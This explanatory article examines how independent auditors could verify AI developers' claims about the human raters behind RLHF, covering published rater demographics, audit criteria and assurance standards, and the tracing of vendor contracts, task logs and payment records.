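# How an outside auditor could verify a developer's claims about who provided human feedback

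## What do developers say about the people who rate their models?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text in a likely way. Companies use RLHF to turn it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The people who supply the judgments are called raters, and most are paid. Company papers also call them labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors. A developer, the company that trains the model, sometimes reports how many raters it used, where they live, their age or profession, and how it chose them. Readers mostly have to take these statements on trust.

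### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF in four steps. A rater compares two or more answers to the same prompt and ranks them, for instance by how harmful they are. If several raters have judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgments, for example by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

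If two answers differ in score by Δ, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^−Δ). A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model therefore summarizes what a particular set of people preferred, and the developer applies it to conversations that no rater saw. Some developers now use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains on the choices themselves, but it depends on the raters just as much.

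One rater can have a lot of influence on the feedback used to train a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons.

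Developers often find raters through a vendor, a firm or platform that recruits, manages or pays them. OpenAI found the InstructGPT raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where workers choose small tasks and are paid for each one. In both projects the researchers also talked to raters directly in chat rooms. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier OpenAI project, a model that summarises text, in which the researchers worked even more closely with raters. They hired and trained the raters themselves and built a website on which each had a profile. The more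 intermediaries there are, the less a developer needs to know about its raters, so an auditor who visits only the developer may find little more than account numbers.

### Why it can matter who they are

Which facts about the raters matter depends on what the developer wants from their judgments. Coyne distinguishes three uses. In the first, which he calls extension, raters judge as the developer's own staff would, only faster and in greater numbers. In the second, they provide evidence, either about a factual matter, which requires people who know the subject, or about what a community thinks, which requires something like a poll. In the third, they have the authority to settle how the model should behave, as a sort of "mini-legislature", and that authority depends on random or representative selection. A false statement about the raters' countries does little damage to the first use but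 invalidates the third. A false statement about medical qualifications invalidates a claim to expert evidence.

People often disagree about which response is better. Bai and colleagues compared the choices of Anthropic's researchers and the hired raters on 320 comparisons and found agreement of only about 63%, where chance would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues found that the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Neither figure isolates age, sex or nationality, so neither is evidence of a cultural divide. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of raters outside them with 69.6%. The small gap is reassuring only for people like those already hired, because the groups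 did not follow demographic lines and every rater had passed the same screening, which included a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers.

### What the early papers disclosed

The two 2022 papers are still the most detailed accounts OpenAI and Anthropic have given of the people who rate their general-purpose assistants. The papers are dated, but they show what a developer can publish about its raters if it chooses to, and where such figures are weak.

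Ouyang and colleagues report hiring about 40 contractors. OpenAI could not hire by demographic criteria "for legal reasons", so it asked candidates for which cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. It later sent the raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 answered.

Bai and colleagues describe a looser arrangement, in which Anthropic invited US-based MTurk workers who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification. The researchers then reviewed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data at that point, and kept those whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated. These workers and those hired through Upwork formed a "select" group of around 30. The general MTurk pool mainly did red-teaming, which meant provoking the model into harmful answers and picking the more harmful one. Anthropic surveyed both groups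 anonymously.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues, general pool | Bai and colleagues, select group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Female | 44% | 52% | 46% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| College degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

The InstructGPT survey of raters received only 19 answers, so each person accounts for about five percentage points. The 22% who gave their nationality as Filipino were four people, as were the 22% who gave it as Bangladeshi. More than half of the 40 or so raters did not answer, and there is no evidence on whether they resembled those who did.

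The claim about where raters live has even weaker support. Ouyang and colleagues write that their raters mostly live in the United States or Southeast Asia, but their survey table covers gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, not residence. The table also has no row for South Asians, so the 53% who chose "Southeast Asian" as their ethnicity may well include the Bangladeshi raters. OpenAI may have known from its vendors where the raters lived, but an auditor could not confirm it from the survey.

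The Anthropic figures have a different problem because they count people, while the model learns from labels, the individual judgments those people record. When 20 people produce four fifths of the data, the average age of all the raters is nearly irrelevant. The two groups in the table also differ in age, with under-35s making up a quarter of the general pool and almost half of the select group. They did different work as well. The dataset holds roughly 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness, and red-teaming fell mainly to the general pool. That pool therefore probably had more influence on what counts as "harmful" in the data, and the select group on what counts as "helpful". A single demographic table for all raters would hide these differences in age, work and number of labels.

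Both companies kept the surveys anonymous, and Anthropic collected no identifying information. This was a decent way to treat workers, but it means that nobody, including Anthropic, can now match survey answers to the people who gave them or to the labels those people produced. An auditor could confirm that the survey forms exist and that the totals are correct, but could not find the 53-year-old respondent to verify her age.

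Developers at the time usually surveyed their raters on a voluntary basis. Stiennon and colleagues assured raters that the results would not affect hiring or firing, and received 21 responses. They found that their raters were more likely to be White and American. At Google, Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) published separate demographic tables in *LaMDA* for the people who talked with their dialogue model and those who judged its safety. They acknowledged that 25-to-34-year-olds were over-represented.

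Ouyang and colleagues thank their raters by name in their acknowledgements. For an auditor, this is the most useful disclosure of the period, though OpenAI probably didn't intend it as one. The list has 40 entries, one of them repeated, which fits the stated "about 40 contractors" well. It doesn't show what each person did, or how much, but it gives an outsider people to look for.

### How the detail fell away

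Later documents contain much less. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public papers, technical reports and system cards (the safety and testing documents that developers publish with a model) of six model series: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He asked ten questions about each, including who chose the goals of training, how the developer hired and prepared raters, how much preference data it collected and whether it published any. He graded the answers from 0, for no information, to 4, for information complete enough to meet open-science standards. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta ever disclosed high-quality information, all of it in their early papers, and they disclosed less or nothing in later releases.

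Developers disclose very little about the people who rate their models. Chalkidis found nothing new about OpenAI's hiring in the documents from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Meta described in some detail how it tested candidate raters for Llama 2, but not their number or demographics. Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these include preference data. For Gemma and Qwen, Chalkidis could enter only "N/A". Anthropic's 2024 card for Claude 3 mentions "several data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers who choose preferred outputs, and the Claude 4 card of May 2025 has a similar passage. The 2022 paper described two groups and included headcounts and a survey table, but the Claude 3 passage gives none of these details and discloses only that vendors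 are involved.

Chalkidis suggests several reasons besides commercial secrecy why developers disclose little about human feedback. Their reports now focus on new capabilities and test results, and they may have little new to say about human feedback. They also rely more on feedback from other models. Meta acknowledged that models generated most of the training data for Llama 3's later stages. This reliance makes any claim about raters harder to interpret, because a developer could describe its raters accurately but omit that their judgments made up only a small part of the data.

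Raters are harder to identify when a developer uses data that other companies collected. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but it also trained the reward models on data that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Some of the people who shaped Llama 2 were therefore MTurk workers hired by a competitor, and even a complete list of Meta's own raters would not have included them.

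The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures disclosure more broadly, shows a similar pattern. Academic researchers have compiled it since 2023, scoring companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41 points, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, since the team rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies also withdrew information that they had given before, and fewer took part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary page for the same edition, 30% of the companies that the team approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

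Twelve of the Index's 2025 indicators concern how a company acquired its data, including data that people created for the purpose and the instructions given to the workers. Companies tended to score poorly on this group. In 2023 the Index found every company opaque about data labour. Companies disclosed more in the 2024 edition, but much of the new information on labour was statements that they used none. Such a claim is awkward to check, because an auditor would have to look for vendor payments that would contradict it, and then ask whether the company had trained on human feedback collected by anyone else.

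*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) reviews OpenAI's reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 to the present and concludes that they disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate the deployed systems from a plurality of viewpoints. The paper treats RLHF as a hybrid of a survey, because it selects people, asks them questions and aggregates their answers, and content moderation, because those answers determine what a model may produce. It argues that current practice falls short of established survey standards, including in how it defines the population the raters are meant to represent.

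This conclusion seems right. An auditor can check whether 40 raters were a fair sample of a named population, such as English-speaking adults in the United States, but not of an unnamed one. A developer can reply that it never promised representativeness, and Ouyang and colleagues said that their raters did not represent everyone the model would affect. That position is consistent under Coyne's extension use, but not when a company presents the same kind of data as the values of the public.

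### Claims that an auditor could test today

Developers now make their precise statements about raters in product announcements, especially where expertise is a selling point. The clearest example is OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, which describes a network of over 260 doctors across 26 specialties, 49 languages and 60 countries and says their feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds". When OpenAI launched its health product in January 2026, The Decoder reported that these doctors had commented on model outputs more than 600,000 times, in 30 focus areas. On its Academy site, OpenAI says they have reviewed more than 700,000 health responses.

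An auditor could test each of these numbers, but would first need to establish what it counts. OpenAI writes "across 60 countries", while The Decoder writes that the doctors "practiced across 60 countries". A physician who trained in one country and now works in another could count toward one country or both, depending on the reading. The 260 people average about four per country, so some countries probably have only one doctor, and an error in that doctor's record would change the country total. The two volume figures may also count different things, since one response can receive several comments.

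An auditor can start checking the claim with simple arithmetic. If 260 physicians shared 700,000 reviews equally, each would have done about 2,700. At five minutes per review, which is only a guess, the reviews would take about 58,000 hours in total. That is possible over two years or more, but work on that scale leaves invoices, log-in records and timestamps, and their absence would count against the claim.

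In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, executives say the physicians help to "train and evaluate" the health features. That description covers both doctors who write test questions and doctors whose preferences are used to train a reward model. Only the second group provided feedback on which the model trained, and the headcount of 260 does not show how many doctors are in each group.

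Anthropic's statement in the Claude 4 card is testable in a much weaker sense. An auditor could ask for contracts with "several" platforms and confirm the claim within a day, but would learn almost nothing about who the raters were. Vague statements are easy to verify, so a developer that expects an audit has some reason to be vague. A regulator who wants useful audits would have to prescribe what developers must state. The European Union and other jurisdictions have begun to write disclosure duties for AI developers, though a duty to publish information does not by itself require a developer to prove it.

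### Disclosing and verifying

A disclosure is a statement by an interested party. To verify it, someone independent has to obtain evidence that would look different if the statement were false. The Transparency Index does not attempt this or claim to. IBM's 95 points measure how much IBM has published. Chalkidis puts "auditing" in quotation marks when describing his own survey, since he worked from documents alone.

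His survey also shows how a published figure can change meaning when it is repeated, even without bad faith. He writes that the InstructGPT raters were based predominantly in Southeast Asia (53%) and the United States (17%), but the first number comes from the question on ethnicity and the second from the question on nationality. He describes Anthropic's raters as solely US-based and 68% white. The 68% covers only the 28 select workers, not the 115 others, and Bai and colleagues, in their account of hiring, describe only the MTurk workers as US-based. Anyone can catch these errors by checking the papers, but readers would have no source to check for a similar error in OpenAI's or Anthropic's original tables.

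Claims about the physicians are a little easier to check. *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, published by Becker's, lists names and employers from OpenAI's May 2025 report on HealthBench, its test of how well models handle health questions. A company spokesperson said that many of the 260 physicians had taken part in that project. A reader could call a hospital in Pittsburgh and learn whether a doctor of that name works there. The hospital would not know how many responses the doctor reviewed or whether any of those reviews were used in training. OpenAI and any vendors it used have those records.

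## What exactly would an auditor be asked to confirm?

Before an auditor asks a developer or vendor for records, someone has to settle what those records should prove. Suppose a developer writes that its newest model learned from "4,000 raters in 30 countries, half of them women, none paid below the local living wage, drawn at random from the vendors' pools". (A living wage is the pay a worker needs for a decent standard of living in a particular place.) Two competent auditors could check this claim and disagree, because one might count accounts and the other people, or one might take "in 30 countries" to mean nationality and the other residence.

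### Making the claim testable

Auditors test a claim against definitions and thresholds, which they call criteria. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the main international standard for checking statements other than past financial results. Under this standard, an auditor should take on the work only if the criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances should get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions do not qualify, so a developer that claimed to use "a diverse and fairly paid group of raters" would have to define "diverse" and "fairly paid" before anyone could audit the claim. This is true even of a lighter audit, because the test for criteria is the same at every level of assurance, meaning the confidence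 that the auditor's conclusion gives.

One possible set of criteria for the invented claim looks like this:

| Words in the claim | What they leave open | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| "4,000 raters" | Accounts or people? Does someone who only took the entry test count? | 3,960 to 4,040 different people, each with at least one label in the model's training data |
| (no period) | One project, one year or the company's whole history? | Labels from January 1 to December 31, 2025 |
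| "in 30 countries" | Nationality, residence or place of work? | The country where the rater did most of the work, with a headcount for each |
| "half of them women" | According to whom? What about people who gave no answer? | 48% to 52% of those who answered a survey question, with the number of non-answers |
| "none paid below the local living wage" | Whose figure for the living wage? Which hours? | Effective hourly pay at or above a named benchmark for the region, every month, without exception |
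| "drawn at random from the vendors' pools" | Which pools? Before or after screening? | Everyone on a dated list had a known chance of an invitation, and the developer reports how many dropped out at each later stage |

Effective hourly pay is the money a rater keeps after fees and costs, divided by all hours worked, paid and unpaid.

The ranges in the table are tolerances for error. An error is material if it could change a decision a reader bases on the claim, and finding 3,970 raters instead of 4,000 would hardly do that. But auditors also add small errors together. If the list held 30 duplicates, 30 invented people and 30 people whose labels the developer had thrown away, each error alone would fall within the tolerance, but together they would reduce the headcount to 3,910. "None" is stricter, since one underpaid rater makes the statement false. A developer that means "almost none" would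 do better to write "at least 99%", which an auditor can test on a manageable sample.

The developer would probably write these definitions itself. ISAE 3000 allows this as long as they do not mislead the people who will rely on them, so the auditor has to check for definitions that favor the developer. If the criteria did not require a headcount per country, a developer with 3,971 raters in one country and one in each of 29 others could claim to have raters in 30 countries without disclosing that nearly all of them were in one.

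### Half the raters, a third of the labels

Counting labels instead of raters can change the answer more than mistakes in the records do. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 raters produce 80% of the labels. Women make up 100 of those 400 raters and 1,900 of the other 3,600. Half of the raters are therefore women, but women produce only about 31% of the labels if raters within each group produce equal numbers of labels.

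| | Raters | Women | Share of all labels | Labels by women, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busiest raters | 400 | 100 (25%) | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 3,600 | 1,900 (53%) | 20% | 10.6% |
| Total | 4,000 | 2,000 (50%) | 100% | 30.6% |

Half the raters are women, as the developer says, but women gave only about 31% of the labels. The calculation assumes that women and men within each group work at the same rate, so the result comes from the gap between the groups. A busy rater gives on average 36 times as many labels as one of the others. A few people can supply most of the labels in practice too. When Bai and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's workers, roughly 20 raters had supplied about 80% of the data.

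The right figure depends on the reader's purpose. A trade union counting the women a developer employed needs the headcount, as does anyone checking pay, because each underpaid person matters however few labels they gave. A researcher who wants to know whose judgments shaped the model needs the label count. Under ISAE 3000, criteria are incomplete if they leave out something that could reasonably affect readers' decisions. An auditor could cite this rule to require both numbers when a developer uses its raters as evidence that the model reflects a broad public. The case for requiring both would be weaker if the same statement about raters appeared in a report on employment.

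### Five links that must all hold

Even with good criteria, the claim depends on a chain of separate facts:

1. The person exists and is human. A ghost rater is someone in the records who does not exist or did not do the work credited to them.
2. The attributes are true. The rater really is a woman, or really works in Kenya.
3. That person did the work. A verified rater may have lent the account to a cousin, or pasted in answers from a chatbot.
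4. Pay and selection were as stated.
5. The developer used the labels to train the model it names.

Small failure rates at each link can add up to a large one. If each of the five links fails for 5% of the 4,000 people on the list, and no two failures fall on the same person, a quarter of the entries are bad, leaving 3,000 raters. If the same 5% fail every time, 3,800 are left. The true figure is probably in between, because failures tend to cluster. For example, an invented rater has no real age or country either. This arithmetic doesn't apply to random selection, which is a property of the whole draw and can't be checked from one person's file.

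Auditors also distinguish between the claims that a published list or total implies, which they call assertions. They include existence (everything on the list is real), completeness (nothing is missing) and accuracy (the details are right). To test existence, an auditor picks a name from the developer's list and looks for the person. To test completeness, the auditor starts from another source, such as a vendor's invoices or the labels themselves, and looks for people the list omits.

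Under ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), the Singapore edition of an international standard, financial auditors assess the risk of error separately for each assertion, because some are more prone to error than others. The same approach suits the invented claim. A developer that advertises 4,000 raters has a motive to list too many, so existence is the main worry. For "none paid below the local living wage", the worry is completeness, because the developer might leave out 500 people whom a subcontractor hired at low wages. Everyone on its list could still be real and well paid, and no sample from that list, however large, would expose the omission.

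### Did the labels train the model?

The fifth link is easy to overlook because even perfect identity and payroll records contain no evidence about it. Developers routinely discard labels. In Anthropic's 2022 project, raters marked how strongly they preferred one answer, and Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the preference was stronger than the weakest option on the scale. People who were often unsure therefore had less influence on the training data than their hours would suggest. In the invented claim, if the developer had dropped every label from 300 of the 4,000 paid raters, only 3,700 people would have helped train the model.

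The criteria should also name a model version and a dataset, since a product name may cover several of each. Bai and colleagues, for example, gathered their data in three batches of about 86,000, 54,000 and 22,000 comparisons, the last over roughly five weeks. Most of their results come from models trained on the first two batches, while their "online" models used all three. A rater who joined during the last batch therefore helped train only some of the models in the paper.

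Feedback from other models complicates the claim further. Chalkidis describes the basic method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A developer writes down its objectives and prompts a model to produce answers that follow them. It then trains on pairs in which these answers are labeled better than unguided ones, so no rater has to compare the two. Deliberative alignment, a related technique, does something similar for the written reasoning that newer models produce before they answer.

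Suppose the 4,000 raters gave a million labels and models supplied nine million more. People then account for 10% of the feedback, and women's share falls from 31% to about 3%. The developer's claim would still be true, but ISAE 3000 counts omissions as misstatements, so an auditor could object if readers were likely to conclude that the model was shaped mainly by human judgment. The simplest remedy is a criterion that requires the developer to publish the number of human labels and model labels for each stage of training.

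Those totals would not measure how much each kind of label influenced the final model. If the developer had used the million human labels to train the model that produced the other nine million, the raters' preferences would have influenced far more than 10% of the labels. If it had used the human labels only in an early stage that later training largely overrode, their effect would be smaller. An auditor with access to the training files can count the labels of each kind, but should be reluctant to attest to how much each kind mattered. Proving technically that particular data went into a particular model is a separate and harder problem.

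### What the auditor would sign

Auditors offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to bring the risk of a wrong conclusion down to an acceptably low level, and then they give an opinion in positive terms. For the invented claim, it might read:

> The Company states that the Model was trained on feedback from 4,000 raters in 30 countries, that half of them were women, that none were paid below the local living wage, and that all were drawn at random from the vendors' pools. In our opinion, this claim is fairly stated, in all material respects, based on the criteria in the appendix.

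An auditor's conclusion falls short of certainty because auditors examine only selected items, and most of their evidence is persuasive but not conclusive. ISAE 3000 does not attach a percentage to either limited or reasonable assurance.

For limited assurance, auditors accept a higher risk of being wrong and do less work. They may rely mainly on questions to staff and on checks that the figures look plausible, with little or no evidence from outside the company. The conclusion is a double negative:

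> Based on the work described below, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the Company's statement about the number, countries, sex, pay and selection of its raters is materially wrong under the criteria in the appendix.

IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) has model wording of this type, with a warning that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in the fuller kind of engagement. The difference is serious for claims about raters, because a developer whose vendor has invented some of them may believe they are real. The developer would then answer an auditor's questions sincerely, and the totals would look plausible. Auditors may also treat documents as genuine unless they have a reason for doubt, although even in a limited engagement they must follow up any sign of a material error. The auditor's report has to summarise the work done,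 and readers can learn more from that summary than from the conclusion, since an auditor who only interviewed the developer's staff could sign the same conclusion as one who telephoned raters.

A third kind of engagement gives no assurance at all. Under IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400, the client and the auditor agree on a list of checks, and the auditor performs them and reports the results. Readers draw their own conclusions. With invented results, such a report on the claim might say:

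> We compared the Company's list of 4,000 raters with the vendors' payment files and found 3,988 of them in the files. We used a random number generator to pick 100 raters from the list and telephoned them. Of these, 81 answered, and 79 of them said they had done the work. We express no opinion on the Company's statement.

Auditors call this an agreed-upon procedures engagement. Two auditors who carry out the same procedures should get equivalent results, so the report has to use plain verbs such as "compare", "trace" and "recalculate". ISRS 4400 warns against "we certify" and "we verify", which imply an opinion. A developer with only this kind of report would be claiming more than its auditor could if it advertised its raters as "independently verified". The word "independently" might also be wrong, because the international code of ethics for accountants does not require independence for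 this kind of work. The report must still disclose whether any independence rules applied.

Whoever chooses the checks can strongly influence the result. An auditor must refuse procedures unsuited to the purpose, and one warning sign is a selection designed to sway readers, such as a plan to telephone only raters whom the developer has nominated. Agreed-upon procedures could work well for a regulator that knows which facts it wants. They suit the general public less well, because few readers could judge what 79 confirmations out of 100 calls imply about 4,000 people.

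The applicable standard depends partly on where the developer publishes its claim. For a product page or a system card, an auditor would use ISAE 3000. For a sustainability report, the IAASB has written a newer standard, ISSA 5000, with the same two levels of assurance. ISSA 5000 takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, though auditors may use it earlier. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) gives labour practices as an example of a topic such reports cover. Raters' pay fits easily under that topic, but the question of which labels trained which model fits less well. ISSA 5000 also covers only engagements in which the company measures and the auditor tests the result. Auditors can adapt ISAE 3000 to do the counting themselves, which would be useful if nobody trusted the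 developer's figures.

ISAE 3000 permits an auditor to reach separate conclusions on separate parts of a claim, at different levels of assurance. That would probably be the most honest outcome for the invented claim. An auditor can check headcount and pay against transaction records, so reasonable assurance may be possible. Evidence for the share of women comes largely from what raters say about themselves, so limited assurance may be all that an auditor can offer. Any conclusion about "drawn at random" depends on whether anyone kept a selection log, a record of whom the developer or vendor invited, screened, accepted, rejected and removed.

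If nobody kept a record of the random selection and no other evidence can replace it, an auditor hired to give reasonable assurance on the entire claim cannot switch to limited assurance, because missing evidence is not an acceptable reason for the change. The auditor must withdraw, decline to give a conclusion, or give a qualified one. A qualified conclusion would say that the claim is fairly stated "except for" the possible effects of the missing evidence on random selection.

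## Which records would show who did the work, and how many must be checked?

Human feedback often passes through several companies on its way to a model, and each keeps its own records of the work. This helps an auditor because a vendor can alter its own files fairly easily but will struggle to keep them consistent with those of a customer, a payment company and the raters.

### The records, from contract to training data

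| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can prove | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master contract (general terms between developer and vendor) | Both | That they did business, and who may audit whom | A side letter changes the terms |
| Work orders (one for each project) | Both | The task, dates, price and any required countries or skills | Backdating, or a vague description of the task |
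| Subcontracts | Vendor and subcontractor | That another firm supplied raters | The vendor conceals them |
| Vendor invoices | Both | What the vendor billed | Extra hours or people |
| Rater agreements | Vendor, sometimes the rater | That someone accepted terms under a certain name | Invented signatures or borrowed identities |
| Payout files | Vendor | Whom the vendor says it paid | An edited spreadsheet, or many "raters" with one bank account |
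| Task logs | Whoever runs the labelling software | Which account gave which label, and when | Shared log-ins, automated clicking or altered times |
| Training-data manifest (list of the data in a training run) | Developer | Which labels the developer says it used | The developer writes or edits it afterwards |

Contracts and work orders show what the parties agreed, which may differ from what happened. A work order for 200 nurses is good evidence that the developer asked for nurses, but not that nurses did the work. Invoices have a similar limit. Google's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024), a template for service contractors that is not specific to rating, requires itemized invoices but states that the rates for services "are not wage rates". A bill for $30 an hour therefore doesn't show what a rater received.

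Some raters have no agreement for an auditor to inspect. According to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), many data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa lack written terms of employment. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) contrasts outsourcing firms, which employ people under contracts, with platforms such as MTurk, which pay by the task without a labour contract. For a platform rater, the closest record to a contract may be a log entry showing that someone clicked "accept".

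Written contracts can also mislead. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five people who had reviewed online content for the outsourcing firms Sama and Teleperformance use their right under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to request a copy of the personal data the firms held about them. Four of the five received a contract or appointment letter. One moderator's job title was Swahili customer service representative, so an auditor who searched Teleperformance's staff list for "moderator" would have missed this person. Two Sama workers at the same location had confidentiality agreements with differently named companies, "Samasource Kenya Limited" and "Samasource Kenya Private Limited". An auditor who asked only one of these companies for a list of its workers might have received an incomplete list.

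Companies also keep some records longer than others. Teleperformance told one worker that it kept employment data for five years after a job ended, as Kenyan law requires. It told another that it deleted attendance records and system access logs once an employee's account had been inactive for more than 12 or 20 months. An auditor who arrived two years later could probably confirm that both people had worked there, but not what they had done.

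Task logs are the most useful link because they connect an account to a label. GIZ describes systems that monitor workers' keystrokes and errors in real time, so the logs can be very detailed. The vendor does not always control them. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies, describes a labelling platform that Microsoft hosts and that vendors such as Appen connect their workers to. An auditor could then compare the customer's logs with the vendor's payment records, which is better than getting both from the same firm.

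### Testing in both directions

An auditor can trace the records in either direction. Starting from the labels tests whether the raters behind them exist. The auditor picks a label at random from the training-data manifest and uses the task log to find which account produced it and when. The vendor's files link the account to a name and an agreement, and the payout file should show a payment for that period. The payment company can confirm that the money arrived, and the auditor can then contact the person. If the auditor can't find a person, the label may have come from a ghost rater.

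A sample drawn from the developer's own list of workers cannot reveal anyone the developer left out. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its audit-sampling standard, *AS 2315*, directs auditors who are looking for omissions to sample from a source that would include the missing items. To find unrecorded debts, for example, an auditor can check the payments a company made later.

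For raters, the auditor starts by picking payouts from the payment company's records, then finds the labels each recipient produced and checks whether the developer counted that person. If the developer had left out 500 low-paid people hired by a subcontractor, as in the earlier example, the main vendor's payouts would not include their names, but they would include transfers to a company. The auditor has to investigate each such transfer and repeat the test on the subcontractor's own payouts.

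A mismatch between payments and labels does not prove fraud. A payment without labels could be for training, supervising other raters or working on another client's project, and a label without a payment could come from an unpaid trial. But a vendor could also hide a rater by falsely attributing the payment to another client's project, so the auditor should ask to see that client's work order. Raters often cannot confirm which client they worked for. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) found that platforms commonly advertise projects under nicknames without naming the client, such as "Spoofy Doo" on the Telus platform. A rater could truthfully confirm working on that project without knowing whose model it trained, and only the vendor's work order would connect the nickname to the developer.

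### Do the totals agree?

Before checking individual raters, an auditor can compare the totals in records that different parties made. Auditors call this reconciliation. The figures below are invented, for a developer that claims 4,000 raters and a million labels:

| Record | Who produced it | Raters | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data manifest | Developer | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Task log | Vendor | 4,150 | 1,080,000 |
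| Invoices | Vendor | not given | 1,080,000 |
| Payout file | Vendor | 4,150 | not given |
| Payment records | Payment company | 3,650 account holders | not given |

The gap of 80,000 labels between the log and the manifest may be harmless, because developers discard labels. If so, the developer should have a list of 80,000 discarded labels, and 150 raters should have had all their labels discarded. The perfect match between the vendor's own records is weak evidence, since the vendor could have generated them all from one file. The gap in the last row is more serious, because the vendor says it paid 4,150 raters but the money went to only 3,650 account holders. Families may share bank accounts, a team leader may collect pay for a group, or one person may be running several rater accounts. The auditor should list every bank account that received pay for more than one rater and investigate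 those first.

Matching totals can hide errors. If a vendor lists 50 fake workers and omits 50 real ones, the headcount stays the same, so the auditor also has to match the records person by person.

Payment records deserve more weight than a vendor's spreadsheet because the payment company has less reason to help the vendor's case. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, treats information from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than a company's own, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. More evidence of the same type does not make up for poor quality, so additional spreadsheets from a vendor are no substitute for a file from its bank.

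If the vendor downloads the bank's file and emails it to the auditor, the vendor has a chance to edit it. A newer paragraph of the standard requires auditors to find out how a company received and handled such electronic information, and to test either whether the company changed it or the controls that should prevent changes. This requirement applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). An auditor of rater claims would do best to log in to the payment company's site or receive the file directly from the company.

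Tax records are valuable for a similar reason. A vendor that reports an invented worker to a tax authority makes a false statement to the government and may owe tax on the invented pay. But freelancers may file their own returns or none, so a missing tax record is weak evidence that a rater was invented. Bank records show that money reached an account, but not that the account's owner did the rating, and a vendor could pay accounts it controls and recover the money.

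An auditor should also ask who owns the vendor. SOMO reports that Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, and that at least nine other data-work companies have received investment from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Scale AI told SOMO that it remains independent, but an auditor checking a claim by Meta should not treat Scale AI's records as those of a disinterested outsider.

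A developer may not have its own headcount for an auditor to compare with its vendors' records. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, a summary of press reporting on outsourcing in Africa, quotes an interviewer who found that people at big companies sometimes did not know how many workers they had. A developer without its own count could only repeat its vendors' figures, so an audit would have to begin with the vendors.

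### Who may inspect the vendor's files?

Much of this evidence belongs to the vendor, so the auditor needs a right to see it. Google's template requires the contractor to keep complete and accurate records, and lets Google or its outside auditor inspect those needed to confirm that the contractor has kept to the agreement. If an invoice is off by more than 3%, the contractor also pays the reasonable costs of the audit. The clause suits billing disputes better than questions about raters. If the work order did not specify the raters' countries, for example, a vendor could argue that records of where they live are irrelevant to compliance.

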